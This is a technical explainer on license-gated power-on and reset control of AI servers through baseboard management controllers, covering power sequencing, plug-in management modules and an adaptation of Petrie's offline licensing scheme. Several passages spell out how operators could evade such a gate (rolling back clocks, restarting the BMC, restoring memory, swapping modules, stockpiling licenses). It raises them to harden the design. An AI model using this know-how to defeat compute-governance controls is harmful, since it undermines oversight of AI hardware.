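# License-gated power-on and reset control in AI servers

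## What would it mean for an AI server to refuse to run without a license?

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's board that can switch the server on, switch it off and reset it. Almost every server has one, and administrators use it to manage machines remotely. With a license gate, the BMC would let the server start, or keep running, only while the server held a license, which is a cryptographically signed message that allows one specific machine to run for a set time or a set amount of use. The issuer is the body that decides who gets a license and signs it. The operator is whoever owns or runs the server.

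Policy researchers have proposed locks of this general kind for the chips that train and run AI models. As far as public sources show, no government or manufacturer uses one on AI servers. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), a July paper on slowing AI chips down, still describes enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals rather than buildable designs. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and classed off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototypes.

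### Inside the machine

An AI server consists of a host and a set of accelerators. The host contains the main processors and memory and runs the operating system. The accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs), do the AI computation. According to the chipmaker NVIDIA, its DGX B300 server has two Intel processors and 2 terabytes of memory to support eight GPUs, and draws about 14.5 kilowatts through twelve power supplies. The baseboard management controller (BMC) sits on a small replaceable module and has its own network port. That port runs at 1 gigabit per second, while each of the eight links that carry traffic between servers runs at 800 gigabits per second.

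In a large installation, the BMC ports connect to a separate management network. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, part of a design guide for clusters of its newer Rubin servers, specifies that this network be physically and logically separate from the ones that carry users' work, and that it connect to every BMC, switch, storage unit and rack power unit. NVIDIA's *Connecting to DGX B300* also advises customers to confine the BMC port to an isolated network. A BMC that had to contact an outside license issuer would therefore need a path out of a network that operators have good reason to keep closed.

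Switching off an AI server with the power button cuts the main supply voltages, but a low-power standby supply keeps the BMC running for as long as the server has electricity. An older board specification, in ManualsLib's *Platform Management*, describes a 5-volt line that works this way. According to Thomas-Krenn's *IPMI Basics*, one power supply with current is enough to run the BMC. On the DGX B300, a slowly flashing green light means that the server is on standby and the BMC has booted. If fewer than three of its twelve power supplies work, the host cannot start, but the BMC remains available. The BMC is therefore already running before the host executes its first instruction, which is when a license gate would have to act.

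An administrator can log in to the BMC from a web browser. NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)* lists the power commands: power on, power off, power cycle, hard reset and orderly shutdown. The administrator can also use the same interface to see each GPU's identity and firmware version and to update firmware.

### The gate, and one server's life under it

Under a license gate, the BMC would check for a valid license before carrying out any power-on command. Without one, it would withhold power from the host, hold chosen parts in reset (a chip in reset has power but executes nothing), or leave devices such as the accelerators disabled. Withholding power would make the server unusable, while disabling only the accelerators would leave an ordinary server that could still store files or run a database.

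Suppose a DGX-type server is sold on condition that it stays with the buyer. Technicians bolt it into a rack, plug in the power cords and connect the management port. Standby power arrives, the BMC boots and a green light begins to flash. With today's machines, the customer then only has to press the power button or start the server remotely through the BMC, as NVIDIA's *First Boot Setup* describes. With a gate, pressing the button would do nothing, because the server has no license yet.

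The BMC first sends the issuer a request that identifies the machine. The issuer finds the serial number in its sales records, confirms that the buyer is the expected one, and returns a license good for, say, 90 days. The BMC checks the license, stores it and lets the host start. From then on, the server checks in periodically to request a new license before the old one runs out. A live connection is not strictly necessary. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes an international halt mechanism, allows licenses to arrive digitally or on physical media, so even a site without an internet link could take part.

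A year later the operator quietly sells the server to a company that the issuer does not recognize. The issuer can stop the server without finding it or sending it a command. It declines the next request, the license expires, and the BMC shuts down the host or blocks the next start. The green light keeps flashing because the BMC still works. The main difference between a license gate and a remote kill switch is that the gate does not depend on a signal, so it eventually stops the machine even if the operator unplugs the network cable, which would defeat a kill switch. The drawback is that an honest operator's server will also stop if its connection breaks or the issuer goes offline, unless the design allows for such failures.

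The 90-day period is arbitrary, and a license could be limited by something other than time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme for AI chips in which a license expires after a specified amount of computational work. Elapsed time would probably be easier for a BMC to count, since it usually monitors temperatures, voltages and fan speeds rather than computational work.

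### What the check depends on

The buyer might try to forge a license, which digital signatures are designed to prevent. The issuer uses a secret number, the private key, to compute a signature from the text of the license. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the text but can't produce a signature for a different text, so if the buyer changes the expiry date, the check fails.

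A buyer who cannot forge a license might try to remove the check. The check would be part of the BMC's firmware, the stored software that starts and runs a device's hardware, so anyone who can install altered firmware can delete the check.

A root of trust protects against altered firmware. It is a protected component that verifies the firmware's signature before other components may start. Its own key must be stored where software cannot change it. Ansari reports that for NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, the manufacturer fuses keys onto the chip.

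Old firmware still carries the manufacturer's genuine signature, so an operator could install a release that predates the gate or has a known flaw. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only go up. Each important release raises the counter, and the device rejects any firmware with a lower number.

The issuer needs to know that a request comes from the machine named in it and that this machine still runs the approved firmware. Attestation provides this through a report of the device's identity and firmware, which the device signs with its private key and the issuer verifies with the corresponding public key. BMCs already on the market include some of these features. Supermicro's *BMC User's Manual* for its X14 and H14 servers covers signed firmware images and remote attestation.

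### Where the idea came from, and what it is for

The idea of licensing AI chips comes mostly from two reports published ten days apart in January 2024. Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote the first, *Secure, Governable Chips*, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). It proposed a security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where applicable, an up-to-date "operating license" from the manufacturer or a regulator. Kulp and six colleagues at the RAND Corporation wrote the second, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. According to its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the report presents two mechanisms for limiting the uses of U.S.-designed high-performance chips. One of them, by Ansari's account, is "offline licensing",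 which reduces a GPU to 1% of its performance when its license expires. Both reports placed the check in the chip, as does James Petrie's circuit-level design. Moving it to the BMC is an extrapolation from their work, and their arguments for security do not necessarily apply there.

Their arguments about purpose are easier to apply here. CNAS named export-control enforcement as the most promising near-term use. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to certain countries, but smugglers still move some chips there, and inspectors cannot check every site. If licenses must be renewed, the issuer can cut off a chip whose owner obtained it in breach of an export agreement. Buyers who expect a machine to stop within weeks will probably pay less for it, which weakens the incentive to smuggle. The same reasoning applies to stolen servers, but the deterrent effect depends on what thieves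 can salvage. A gate on the server's board cannot stop them from moving the accelerators to a board without one.

Sellers might want a gate for reasons of their own. O'Gara and colleagues point to customers who bought NVIDIA's gaming chips in bulk and connected them for AI training, in breach of the company's terms of service. Hardware mechanisms could let a manufacturer restrict each product to its intended market. A later report, CNAS (2024), suggested how a government might make the feature attractive. The U.S. Commerce Department would define a set of security and governance features, and exported hardware with those features would be exempt from new restrictions.

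The most far-reaching purpose is to make it possible to halt AI development. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* presents offline licensing as a "controllable pause button" that would let governments or international bodies stop hardware already in use by not renewing its licenses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes adding a secure processor to AI chips, acknowledges that requiring a license for general use is effectively a remote off-switch. It also suggests a softer version in which the device always permits some basic set of safe actions.

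A gate that served one of these purposes well might serve another badly. To counter smuggling, it has to stop a small number of machines whose holders are determined to keep them running and can open the case. To enforce a halt, it has to stop nearly all machines at once, most of them run by operators who have broken no rule, and governments have to agree on who may withhold the licenses. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* also objects that existing proposals offer only binary control and are aimed at people who should not have the chip, when the danger might come from an AI model running on hardware that its operator holds legitimately. A BMC that can only grant or refuse power would be open to the same objection.

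### Tracking and enforcement

Much of the debate confuses tracking, which means knowing where hardware is or what it is doing, with enforcement, which means stopping it. *Digitizing Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists both tracking how people use exported items and restricting those items to authorized users.

Location verification is the clearest case of tracking. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, a server in a known place sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near. This produces only a report. Someone still has to decide whether to respond to a machine in the wrong country with a phone call, a customs investigation or a shutdown, and only a shutdown needs a gate.

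A gate doesn't strictly need tracking either. An issuer can refuse a license because the buyer has broken a contract, without knowing where the server is. A rule such as "this server may run only in Japan" needs both a gate and tracking, since the issuer must know the location to enforce it. Ansari rates software-based location checks as near-term, ahead of hardware off-switches. A false refusal is also more serious than a false location report, because it stops a machine that was entitled to run, while a false report leads to an awkward inquiry.

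### Why the BMC attracts interest

The main argument for using the BMC is timing, because servers already contain one. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of technical work to secure a lock in the chip adequately, and Ansari allows another four years for such chips to spread widely enough. Supermicro has fitted BMCs across five generations of boards, from its X10 series to its X14, and the BMC chip in the recent ones supports a hardware root of trust. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* explains that administrators can update BMC firmware even when a server is powered off, so a manufacturer could in principle add a license check to machines it sold years ago. Supermicro's BMCs already handle software feature licenses, but these unlock management functions and don't affect whether the server may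 run.

The ability to update firmware does not by itself favor the BMC, because CNAS expected the first operating licenses for chips to arrive as firmware updates too. The BMC's advantages are that it controls power to the whole server, has its own network port, and is running before anything else.

Attackers value the same qualities. NSA (2023) and CISA (2023), two U.S. security agencies, issued joint guidance because operators often leave BMCs poorly protected. NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centers and built nine working exploits. Those warnings concern outsiders who break in. Under a license gate, the operator may also have a motive to break in, and already has the administrator's password and can open the case.

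## Which parts of an AI server can the management controller keep off or reset?

A license gate can act only through circuits that the BMC already controls, and these differ between boards. Some boards cannot start the host unless the BMC switches on the main power supply. On others, the BMC only imitates a press of the power button, and the host may be able to start without it. Public documentation covers host power control fairly well but accelerators less thoroughly. NVIDIA describes how to limit the power of individual GPUs but gives much less detail about keeping one switched off.

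### From the power button to a running host

Intel published the chain of power-on signals, with timings, for the SE8500HW4, a four-processor server board from 2005. The board predates AI accelerators, but it makes a good worked example because its BMC switches on the main power supply itself. The board's standby supply has a budget of 15 watts. Fully equipped, the board needs up to 927 watts more from the 12-volt main supply. A start goes as follows:

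1. An operator presses the power button, whose wire runs to the BMC. The BMC waits 50 milliseconds for the contacts to settle, records the new power state, and sends a button signal of its own to the chipset, the support chips that connect the processors to the rest of the board. This typically takes 1 second.
2. The chipset changes its sleep-state signal, which indicates that the host should leave the off state. This takes about 16 milliseconds.
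3. The BMC switches on the main power supply through a supply-enable line, typically after another 97 milliseconds.
4. Regulators convert the 12 volts into the lower voltages, called rails, that the processors and other chips need. A programmable logic chip handles the power sequencing, which means switching on the rails in a fixed order with checks between steps. A power-good signal then returns to the BMC, typically after 500 milliseconds.
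5. The logic chip and the chipset take the other chips out of reset. The hardware selects one processor, which begins to run the BIOS, the firmware that prepares the host to load an operating system.

The timed steps add up to about 1.6 seconds, and the BMC accounts for about 1.1 seconds of that. A power-on command from the network reaches the BMC first and follows the same route from there.

The BMC could therefore keep the host from starting by either withholding the button signal from the chipset or leaving the supply-enable line off. The supply-enable line is the better place for a gate because the host cannot run without its main supply. Blocking only the button signal might miss other ways of waking the host that the operating system can set up.

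This board already puts conditions on waking the server over the network. When a network card receives a special wake packet, the BMC acts on it only if the BIOS has enabled the feature and the switch that detects an open case is not engaged. A license check would add another condition. The board's "secure mode" disables the front-panel buttons while the server is running, so that a passerby cannot turn it off. The buttons still work when the server is off, so secure mode, unlike a license gate, does not stop someone from turning the server on.

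The BMC can also intervene after power-on. It starts a five-second timer at every power-on or hard reset, and the BIOS must have the timer stopped to show that the selected processor works. If the timer runs out, the BMC resets the host. If it runs out again on the next attempt, the BMC disables that processor, selects another and resets the host once more. If every processor fails, the BMC ignores the recorded failures and tries the processors one at a time. Intel built these controls to get a faulty server running, whereas a license gate would use them to keep a working server from running.

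### Three ways to connect the BMC to the power circuits

On the SE8500HW4, the main power supply stays off unless the BMC drives the supply-enable line. The drawback is that the server depends on the BMC even without a license gate, and Intel states that the board cannot boot without the module that carries the BMC.

The BMC has a smaller role on other boards. *X86 power control*, a program in the open-source BMC firmware project OpenBMC, starts and stops servers with Intel or AMD processors. To start the host, it briefly changes the voltage on a line to the chipset, which responds as if someone had pressed the power button. Khemka (2019) wrote on the project's mailing list that this pulse lasted 200 milliseconds by default, and asked for a way to change it because Facebook's boards needed 1 second. After the pulse, the program watches for the power-OK signal and logs an error if the start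 fails.

If a BMC can only simulate a press of the power button, withholding that signal may not keep the server off. The physical button may have its own path to the chipset, and the chipset may switch on the power supply for other reasons, such as when electricity returns after an outage. For the BMC to block every start, the manufacturer would have to route all start requests through it or give it control of the supply-enable line.

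Manufacturers may not want the power button to depend on the BMC's firmware. With hardware passthrough, the BMC chip instead copies the state of the physical button directly to the chipset. The documentation for *Add SIO Enabled change* (Priyatharshan P, 2020) explains that this leaves the hardware in control most of the time, so a failed BMC is less likely to make the server unusable. Passthrough would also let an operator start an unlicensed server by pressing the button.

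OpenBMC removed that description in December 2021 as outdated, because the program works without passthrough. In 2024, according to OpenBMC's change log, a developer added an option that imitates passthrough in software. A license gate could switch off the software version as long as the gate's own firmware remained intact. The hardware version would be harder to switch off, since it is meant to work when the firmware does not.

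At least one NVIDIA platform seems to use the button-imitating program, since an NVIDIA developer contributed changes to it in October and November 2025 and tested them on a system labeled "nvl32-obmc". The change log does not describe how that platform's power button is wired, so it is unclear whether its BMC could block a start.

The BMC can also send power commands to a separate sequencing chip, as it does on Raptor Computing Systems' boards for IBM's POWER9 processors. This programmable chip requests the main supply, waits for the supply's power-good signal and then brings up the regulators. On a two-processor board, it tracks 15 power-good signals. For each one, it stores one bit for whether it has requested the rail and another for whether the rail is good. It detects faults by taking the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 when they differ, as when a requested rail is not good.

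OpenBMC's *power control*, a separate program from the one for x86 servers, works with ready-made sequencing chips in a similar way. The BMC can keep the server off if the sequencing chip accepts start requests only from the BMC, but if the chip also responds to a button or the chipset, the BMC is again only one of several ways to start the machine.

Real boards mix these designs. Intel's board has both a sequencing chip and a BMC in the power path. Some AMD boards use button signals, but the BMC must first turn on a standby-enable signal. Otherwise, according to OpenBMC, a logic chip on the board keeps control of the power lines and the host cannot power on. A license gate therefore depends more on a server's wiring than on its choice of BMC firmware, although OpenBMC can also block power-on commands in software, and a license check could use this feature.

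### A BMC on a removable module

The standby-enable signal on those AMD boards is part of the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) standard from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. The standard moves the BMC and related security parts from the host's board to a small plug-in module, so that a data center can use the same management hardware with many kinds of server. Intel's 2005 board also had its BMC on a removable module, before the standard existed, and NVIDIA's DGX B300 has one too.

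*Project Argus DC-SCM 2.0* (Nguyen, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes the startup of a DC-SCM module that engineers at Lenovo and Cloudflare designed. The module receives power before the rest of the host's board. A root of trust on the module checks its own firmware, then the BMC's, then the host's boot firmware. The BMC boots and reads an identification chip on the host's board, and it can also authenticate the board cryptographically. The module turns on the board's standby circuits if the board is compatible, but the startup halts if the BMC does not recognize the board.

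At this point the host is still off. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a request to power it on is "typically blocked until a BMC grant", so that the BMC can finish its security checks first. After the grant, a logic chip on the host's board sequences the power.

A license gate would fit naturally where the BMC grants permission to start, because the design already makes the start wait while the BMC runs checks. Those checks cover firmware and security, not who owns the server. The design only "typically" includes this wait, so some boards may start without it.

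Besides blocking a start, the module can turn off the standby-enable signal. Every rail on the host's board then shuts down or drains to less than 5% of its normal voltage, and stays there until the signal returns. Nguyen and colleagues call this a "virtual reseat" because it has the same electrical effect as pulling out the board and plugging it back in. It also cuts power to standby circuits that an ordinary power-off leaves running and that might respond to a wake-up request. The BMC keeps running on its separate supply. The specification does not cover peripherals, so it does not specify what would happen to a GPU baseboard with its own power feed.

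In another module, from the chip company Axiado, a single chip serves as both BMC and root of trust. *Project Tahoe DC-SCM 2.0* (Kondapalli, Gopal and colleagues, 2023) specifies that this chip releases the host from reset only after authenticating the firmware. The server can therefore already hold its host in reset until a cryptographic check succeeds. Adding a license to that check would change the firmware and policy more than the circuitry.

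A common module could spare manufacturers from designing a new gate for every board. But an operator could unscrew and replace such a module, although the Argus module has an internal lock as well as screws.

### What the BMC can do to the accelerators

A management controller that controls the host does not necessarily control each accelerator. In NVIDIA's HGX design, which DGX servers use, eight GPUs sit on a separate baseboard with its own management controller, the HMC. Administrators can restart the HMC through the network address of the server's BMC, using commands listed in NVIDIA's *Redfish Commands for Compute Tray* for Redfish, the standard server-management interface. NVIDIA recommends an orderly restart and warns that a forced one may restart the host or lose data. Either command restarts the controller that manages the GPUs, which is not the same as holding the GPUs themselves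 in reset.

The best-documented control over individual GPUs is a power limit. According to NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, the company's power-management software can use Redfish to set power limits for whole servers, GPUs, processors and memory. It supports DGX systems from the H100 to the GB300. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*, a feature list for the DGX B300, includes power capping, but for GPU limits it lists only querying. It also includes power operations for the system and chassis, but has no separate entry for switching off a single GPU.

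The BMC can probably also detect whether the GPU baseboard has power. CryptoLabs' *IPMI Monitor*, documentation for a third-party monitoring tool, lists two sensors on NVIDIA's DGX systems, one for the baseboard's presence and one for its power-good signal. However, being able to read the power-good signal does not necessarily mean the BMC can control the baseboard's power supply.

A license gate might also use reset lines. Accelerators usually connect to the host through PCI Express, which has a reset signal that can stop a device from operating. The gate would need to keep that signal active, since a brief reset would only restart the device. It is unclear whether the BMC can do this. The Argus module receives a PCI Express reset signal from the host's board but does not send one back. The Tahoe module's specification lists an outgoing reset signal as an alternative use for one pin but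 does not link it to the host's accelerators.

A management controller may depend on the host even to reset its own device. NVIDIA's BlueField network cards, for example, each have their own processors and BMC, but NVIDIA allows the BMC to perform a hard reset only while the host is sending the PCI Express reset signal (on BlueField-2) or a standby signal (on BlueField-3). An accelerator with a similar rule would be a poor target for a license gate, because the operator controls the host.

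The BMC might also cut power to one slot. Servers that let technicians replace parts while the server is running need circuits that can switch those parts off separately. Intel's 2005 board can do this for its memory boards, but the BIOS controls the switching. If a newly inserted memory board fails its test in a way that rules out the chosen memory mode, the BIOS rejects it and turns off its power. The circuit a license gate needs may therefore exist but be controlled by a component other than the BMC. In an HGX server, the GPUs share a baseboard, so a slot-level switch would not necessarily be able to cut power to one GPU alone.

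Many servers also have power-brake signals for quickly reducing a device's power draw, usually to protect an overloaded power supply. The Argus specification assigns the power brake to its faster group of signals and a separate throttle line to the slower one. The specification gives only the signals' names and routing, so it does not show which accelerators would respond or how much they would slow down.

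Control is even more divided in large rack systems. Lenovo's *management options*, for a rack of NVIDIA GB300 servers, lists a BMC for each compute tray and a separate controller for the power shelf that supplies the rack. The switch trays that connect the GPUs have their own BMCs. The paper lists nvidia-smi, which runs under the host's operating system, for GPU management. A gate in one tray's BMC would have no obvious control over the shared power shelf, and turning off the shelf could stop other trays with valid licenses.

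NVIDIA probably has more exact answers in documents it does not publish openly. Its *Collateral References* lists a specification for managing the eight-GPU Hopper baseboard and another for GB200 firmware, but gives only their document numbers on NVOnline, NVIDIA's partner portal, with no public link. Anyone designing a gate for individual GPUs would need those documents or NVIDIA's help.

Still, a license gate can make the server useless for AI without controlling each GPU separately. The GPUs depend on the host to load programs and supply data, so they can do little while the host is off, even if they still have power. It remains uncertain whether a gate could take the milder option of disabling only the GPUs.

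### What each lever does to a running job

These controls would have very different effects if the BMC used them while an AI job was running, as the table shows.

| Lever | Effect on a running job | Documented example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse power-on | None until the server next needs to start | Supply-enable line on Intel's board; BMC grant on DC-SCM modules |
| Hold in reset | The job stops at once and loses everything in the host's memory | Host reset during the Tahoe module's firmware check |
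| Disable a device | A job that needs the device usually fails; other work may continue | Faulty processors on Intel's board, after a reset |
| Throttle | The job continues more slowly | Power limits on DGX systems |
| Cut power | The job stops at once and loses everything in memory | Forced power-off; virtual reseat on DC-SCM modules |

Refusing power-on is the simplest and least disruptive way to enforce a license, but it takes effect only at the next restart. A server may run for months without one, so enforcing an expired license sooner requires a way to stop a running host.

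The BMC could first request an orderly shutdown, which gives the operating system time to save its work. But the operator controls the operating system and could configure it to ignore the request, in which case the BMC would have to force the host off. On Intel's board, the typical timings for a forced shutdown add up to about 4.75 seconds. The chipset accounts for 4.5 of them, because it acts only on a long press of the power button. After a forced shutdown, a training job would lose any progress since it last saved its state.

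The BMC on Intel's board already supports automatic shutdown. It can hold up to 20 rules that each link an event to an action, such as a reset or power-off. Intel configures 12 of them in advance, for events that include high temperature, fan failure and an open case. An expired license could be another such event, but the BMC would need new firmware to recognize it.

Holding the host in reset would stop a running job as abruptly as cutting power, but the server would keep drawing electricity. Once the host is running, reset seems to have little advantage over a power-off for a license gate. Reset makes more sense at startup, when there is no job to lose.

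Throttling is the only option that lets a running job continue, and it is easy to reverse if applied by mistake. It is also weaker enforcement, because a GPU with a lower power limit still computes, and a determined operator could accept the slower speed or add more servers. Throttling an unlicensed server could also slow other servers, because servers training one model together often wait for one another after each step. The operator can also change GPU settings from the host with nvidia-smi, so a gate based on power limits would work only if the BMC's limit took precedence.

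## How would the license check work, step by step?

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a license check that a chipmaker could add to existing AI chips through a firmware update. Petrie wanted the simplest workable version that could be ready within a year. The check runs on the accelerator, so a BMC would need a modified version, but most of the steps would be the same.

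### Petrie's design for an AI chip

Each license is a small file for a single chip. It contains the chip's device ID, a license ID, the number of clock cycles the chip may run for, and a regulator's signature. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits. Petrie chose cycles over finer measures of computing work because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time in use. His design only switches chips on or off, so it does not need information about what they are computing.

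The regulator's public key is part of the chip's firmware, which the chipmaker signs. If an operator replaced the key, the signature would no longer be valid and the chip would not start.

Once the chip has verified its firmware, the license check runs as follows:

1. The chip looks for a license in its permanent memory. It accepts one only if the device ID matches its own, the license ID is higher than any it has used before, the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example) and the signature fits the regulator's public key.
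2. If the chip finds no such license, it reports an error, requests more licenses and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it records the license ID so that the same license cannot work twice. It adds the allowance to a usage meter and then runs normally.
4. The meter counts down as clock cycles pass. At zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 1.

Ideally, the chip would store several licenses and switch from one to the next without interrupting its work. It would have to use them in order, because using license 12 would make license 11 unusable.

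Petrie's example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At an illustrative speed of 2 gigahertz, or 2 billion cycles per second, the license would last 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days. A chip in constant use would need about 63 such licenses a year, and a server with eight chips would need about 505. At 1 gigahertz, each license would last 11.6 days, but the chip would do no more work per license.

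Switching the chip off erases any use left on the meter. To save the balance, the chip would need memory that keeps its contents without power and that the chip can rewrite but an attacker cannot. With the example license, one badly timed restart could waste almost six days of use.

The record of used licenses needs protected memory too. Petrie suggests eFuses, tiny links that the chip can permanently change once, but he estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license used up one fuse, 100 fuses would last about 19 months at 5.8 days per license, or less on a chip that restarts often, since every restart consumes a new license. For 100 fuses to last five years, each license would have to cover about 18 days.

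NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 lists firmware verification and rollback protection. Petrie infers that the chip must have some protected memory, because rollback protection depends on it, but he could not tell how much of it is free. To add the license check to chips already sold, owners would install the new firmware, raise the rollback counter, and send the regulator an attestation report as proof. These reports may not currently include the counter's value, in which case the chipmaker would have to add it.

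This design exists only on paper. In 2024, Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, but he did not have the chips' internal documentation. In 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* included offline licensing in its plan but cautioned that not all of the plan's mechanisms were ready to deploy.

### Adapting the check to a BMC

The BMC version below extrapolates from Petrie's design and is not a published specification. The biggest change is that the BMC meters the hours the host is on instead of clock cycles, because it can detect whether the host is on but cannot count cycles inside the GPUs. A single license can then cover the whole server instead of one chip.

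| Field | Petrie's license for a chip | Sample license for a BMC |
|---|---|---|
| Device ID | One AI chip | Server 00417 |
| License ID | Higher than any used before | 12 |
| Allowance | 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles | 2,160 powered-on hours (90 days) |
| Grace period | None | 168 hours (7 days) |
| Random number | Only in an alternative version | Copied from the BMC's latest request |
| Signature | Regulator's | Issuer's |

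The sample license has no expiry date because the BMC may not know the real date. An operator with the administrator's password could set the BMC's clock back. If the BMC took the time from the network instead, the operator, who runs that network, could supply a false time. An allowance in hours avoids this problem, but the operator must not be able to turn back the count.

OpenBMC already counts the hours a server has been on since its manufacture, using a counter added in Goruganti's *Add Chassis POH Counter*. A license gate could not rely on this counter as it stands. OpenBMC's *chassis state manager* keeps the count in an ordinary file and starts again from zero if the file is missing or damaged. It also saves only whole hours, so an operator who restarted the BMC every 50 minutes could probably keep the count from rising, even though the host ran the whole time.

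A gate could close the second loophole by deducting each hour from the license when the hour starts, so that restarting the BMC would lose the operator time instead of saving it. Closing the first requires a protected counter that only goes up, like the one for rollback protection. There would be too few eFuses to count hours, since five years of operation is almost 44,000 hours. They could count licenses, because five years of 90-day licenses would take only about 20 fuses, but the BMC would still need rewritable protected memory to store the hours left on the current license.

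Petrie offers an alternative for chips that have no suitable memory. When the chip starts, it generates a request containing a new random number. The owner sends the request to the regulator, who signs and returns it. The chip accepts only an answer to its own latest request, so an old answer is useless. After a set number of operations, the chip has to generate a new request.

A BMC that can't trust its clock could use the same method. Even without knowing the date, it could be sure that the issuer signed the answer after the BMC made the request, and it could count hours from the request.

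A chip that loses power also stops computing, so losing its balance does no harm. A BMC, however, can restart while the host keeps running, and OpenBMC's *Phosphor State Manager Documentation* requires that a BMC reset never affect a running server. The reset would erase the BMC's record of the hours left. If the BMC then allowed one day to obtain a new license, an operator could keep the server running without one by blocking the connection and restarting the BMC every day. So even with random numbers, the gate needs some protected memory, at least to count restarts since the last valid license.

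The operator might also tamper with the circuit that measures time. Petrie suggests that chips compare several meters and discard the remaining allowance if the readings disagree. A BMC could do the same with a second timer, perhaps in its root of trust, but an honest operator would then lose the rest of a license if a timer was faulty.

### The five states of the gate

Petrie's chip either has an allowance or does not compute. A server needs states in between, because the BMC has to renew the license before it expires and may have to tolerate a late reply.

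| State | What the BMC does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed | Keeps the host off and requests a license | Valid license: licensed |
| Licensed | Lets the host start and run, and counts the hours | 720 hours left: renewing |
| Renewing | Lets the host start and run, and requests the next license | Valid license: licensed. No hours left: grace |
| Grace | Lets the host keep running, warns the operator and repeats the request | Valid license: licensed. Grace period over: locked |
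| Locked | Shuts down the host and refuses to start it | Valid license: licensed |

With the sample license, a server that runs continuously spends 60 days in the licensed state and up to 30 in the renewing state. If no new license arrives, it has another 7 days of grace before the BMC shuts it down. An honest operator therefore has 37 days to fix a broken connection. The drawback is slow enforcement, because a server that received its license just before the issuer decided to stop it could run for another 97 days.

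Unlicensed and locked servers are both off, but an unlicensed server may be new, while a locked one has passed the end of both its license and its grace period. The issuer might therefore want an explanation or an inspection before licensing a locked server again. The BMC has to store the remaining grace hours in protected memory, or an operator could get a new grace period by restarting the BMC.

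The move to the locked state also depends on a working BMC. Petrie recommends linking usage checks to operations that a chip must perform often and that an attacker would find hard to disable. A BMC has no obvious operation of this kind, because the host can keep computing after the BMC crashes. A manufacturer could add a separate timer circuit that cuts the host's power unless the BMC keeps resetting the timer. However, any BMC crash longer than the timer's limit would then shut down the host even if its license was valid.

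### Online check-ins and hand-carried licenses

At a connected site, the BMC can send a request and receive a license within seconds, without any work by the operator. For chips with no outside connection, Petrie proposes that owners collect the device IDs and send them to the regulator by email or through a website. The regulator would create the licenses, and the chipmaker could distribute them.

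Random numbers make this harder. A technician would have to export a request from each BMC, carry the requests out of the site, and bring back answers to those requests. Each BMC must store its random number during the trip, which could take days. If it restarts and loses the number, it will reject the answer and the technician will have to start over.

Numbered licenses prepared in advance are more convenient. In one visit, a technician could bring five 90-day licenses per server, enough for more than a year. But the issuer could not then stop those servers during that time without sending someone to the site. An isolated site might therefore receive only one or two licenses at a time, while connected sites used random numbers.

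The number of licenses should be manageable either way. A site with 1,000 continuously running servers would need about 4,000 of the sample licenses a year. With Petrie's example license, the same site's 8,000 chips would need about 500,000 a year. Most of the difference comes from how long each license lasts, which Petrie leaves open.

### Reuse, copying and stockpiling

An operator might try to reuse a valid license. The BMC can prevent this by recording each license ID, but only if the operator cannot alter the record. Even if the record is signed, the operator could copy the BMC's memory before using a license and restore it afterward, because the old record's signature would still be genuine. A counter that only goes up lets the BMC detect this, since the counter will be ahead of the restored record. Including a new random number in each license request also prevents reuse, because an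 old license will not match the new number.

Copying a license to other machines fails if each machine has its own device ID and the operator cannot change it. Petrie suggests that a chip without an ID could generate a random one and keep it in protected memory, where the owner can read it to apply for a license. A BMC could also use attestation, so that copying the ID alone would not be enough.

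On many servers, though, the BMC is on a removable module. If the license names only the module, an operator could transfer the license to another server by moving the module. This would not increase the number of running servers, because each module can serve only one at a time, but the issuer would no longer know which server it had licensed. To prevent this, the license could also name the host's board and the GPUs. Some modules can already authenticate the board, and the BMC on a DGX server can read the GPUs' identities. But ordinary repairs, such as replacing a failed GPU, could then invalidate the license unless the issuer approved the change or the license tolerated a few new parts.

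Stockpiling means saving licenses for a time when the issuer stops granting them. To prevent it, Petrie proposes requiring an attestation report showing that a chip has used its earlier licenses before it can receive more. Using random numbers is stricter, because the BMC accepts only an answer to its latest request, so the operator has no licenses to save.

Measuring the allowance in powered-on hours leaves operators another way to stockpile. A server that is off uses no hours, so an operator who expected a halt could license spare servers, leave them off and still have 90 days of use from each one later. The BMC could instead count hours whenever standby power is on, even if the host is off, so that the operator would have to unplug the server to stop the count. Petrie's rule that a server forfeits its allowance when it loses power would prevent that, but every server at a site would need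 a new license after a power cut.

### Where the check would go in OpenBMC

OpenBMC already has a way to block a server from starting. *Fail Boot on Hardware Errors* (Geissler, 2020) describes the feature, which is meant for factories that do not want to ship faulty machines. When the feature is enabled and the BMC logs an error that identifies a faulty part, the BMC stops the host and prevents it from powering on again until someone resolves or deletes the log entry, or restarts the BMC.

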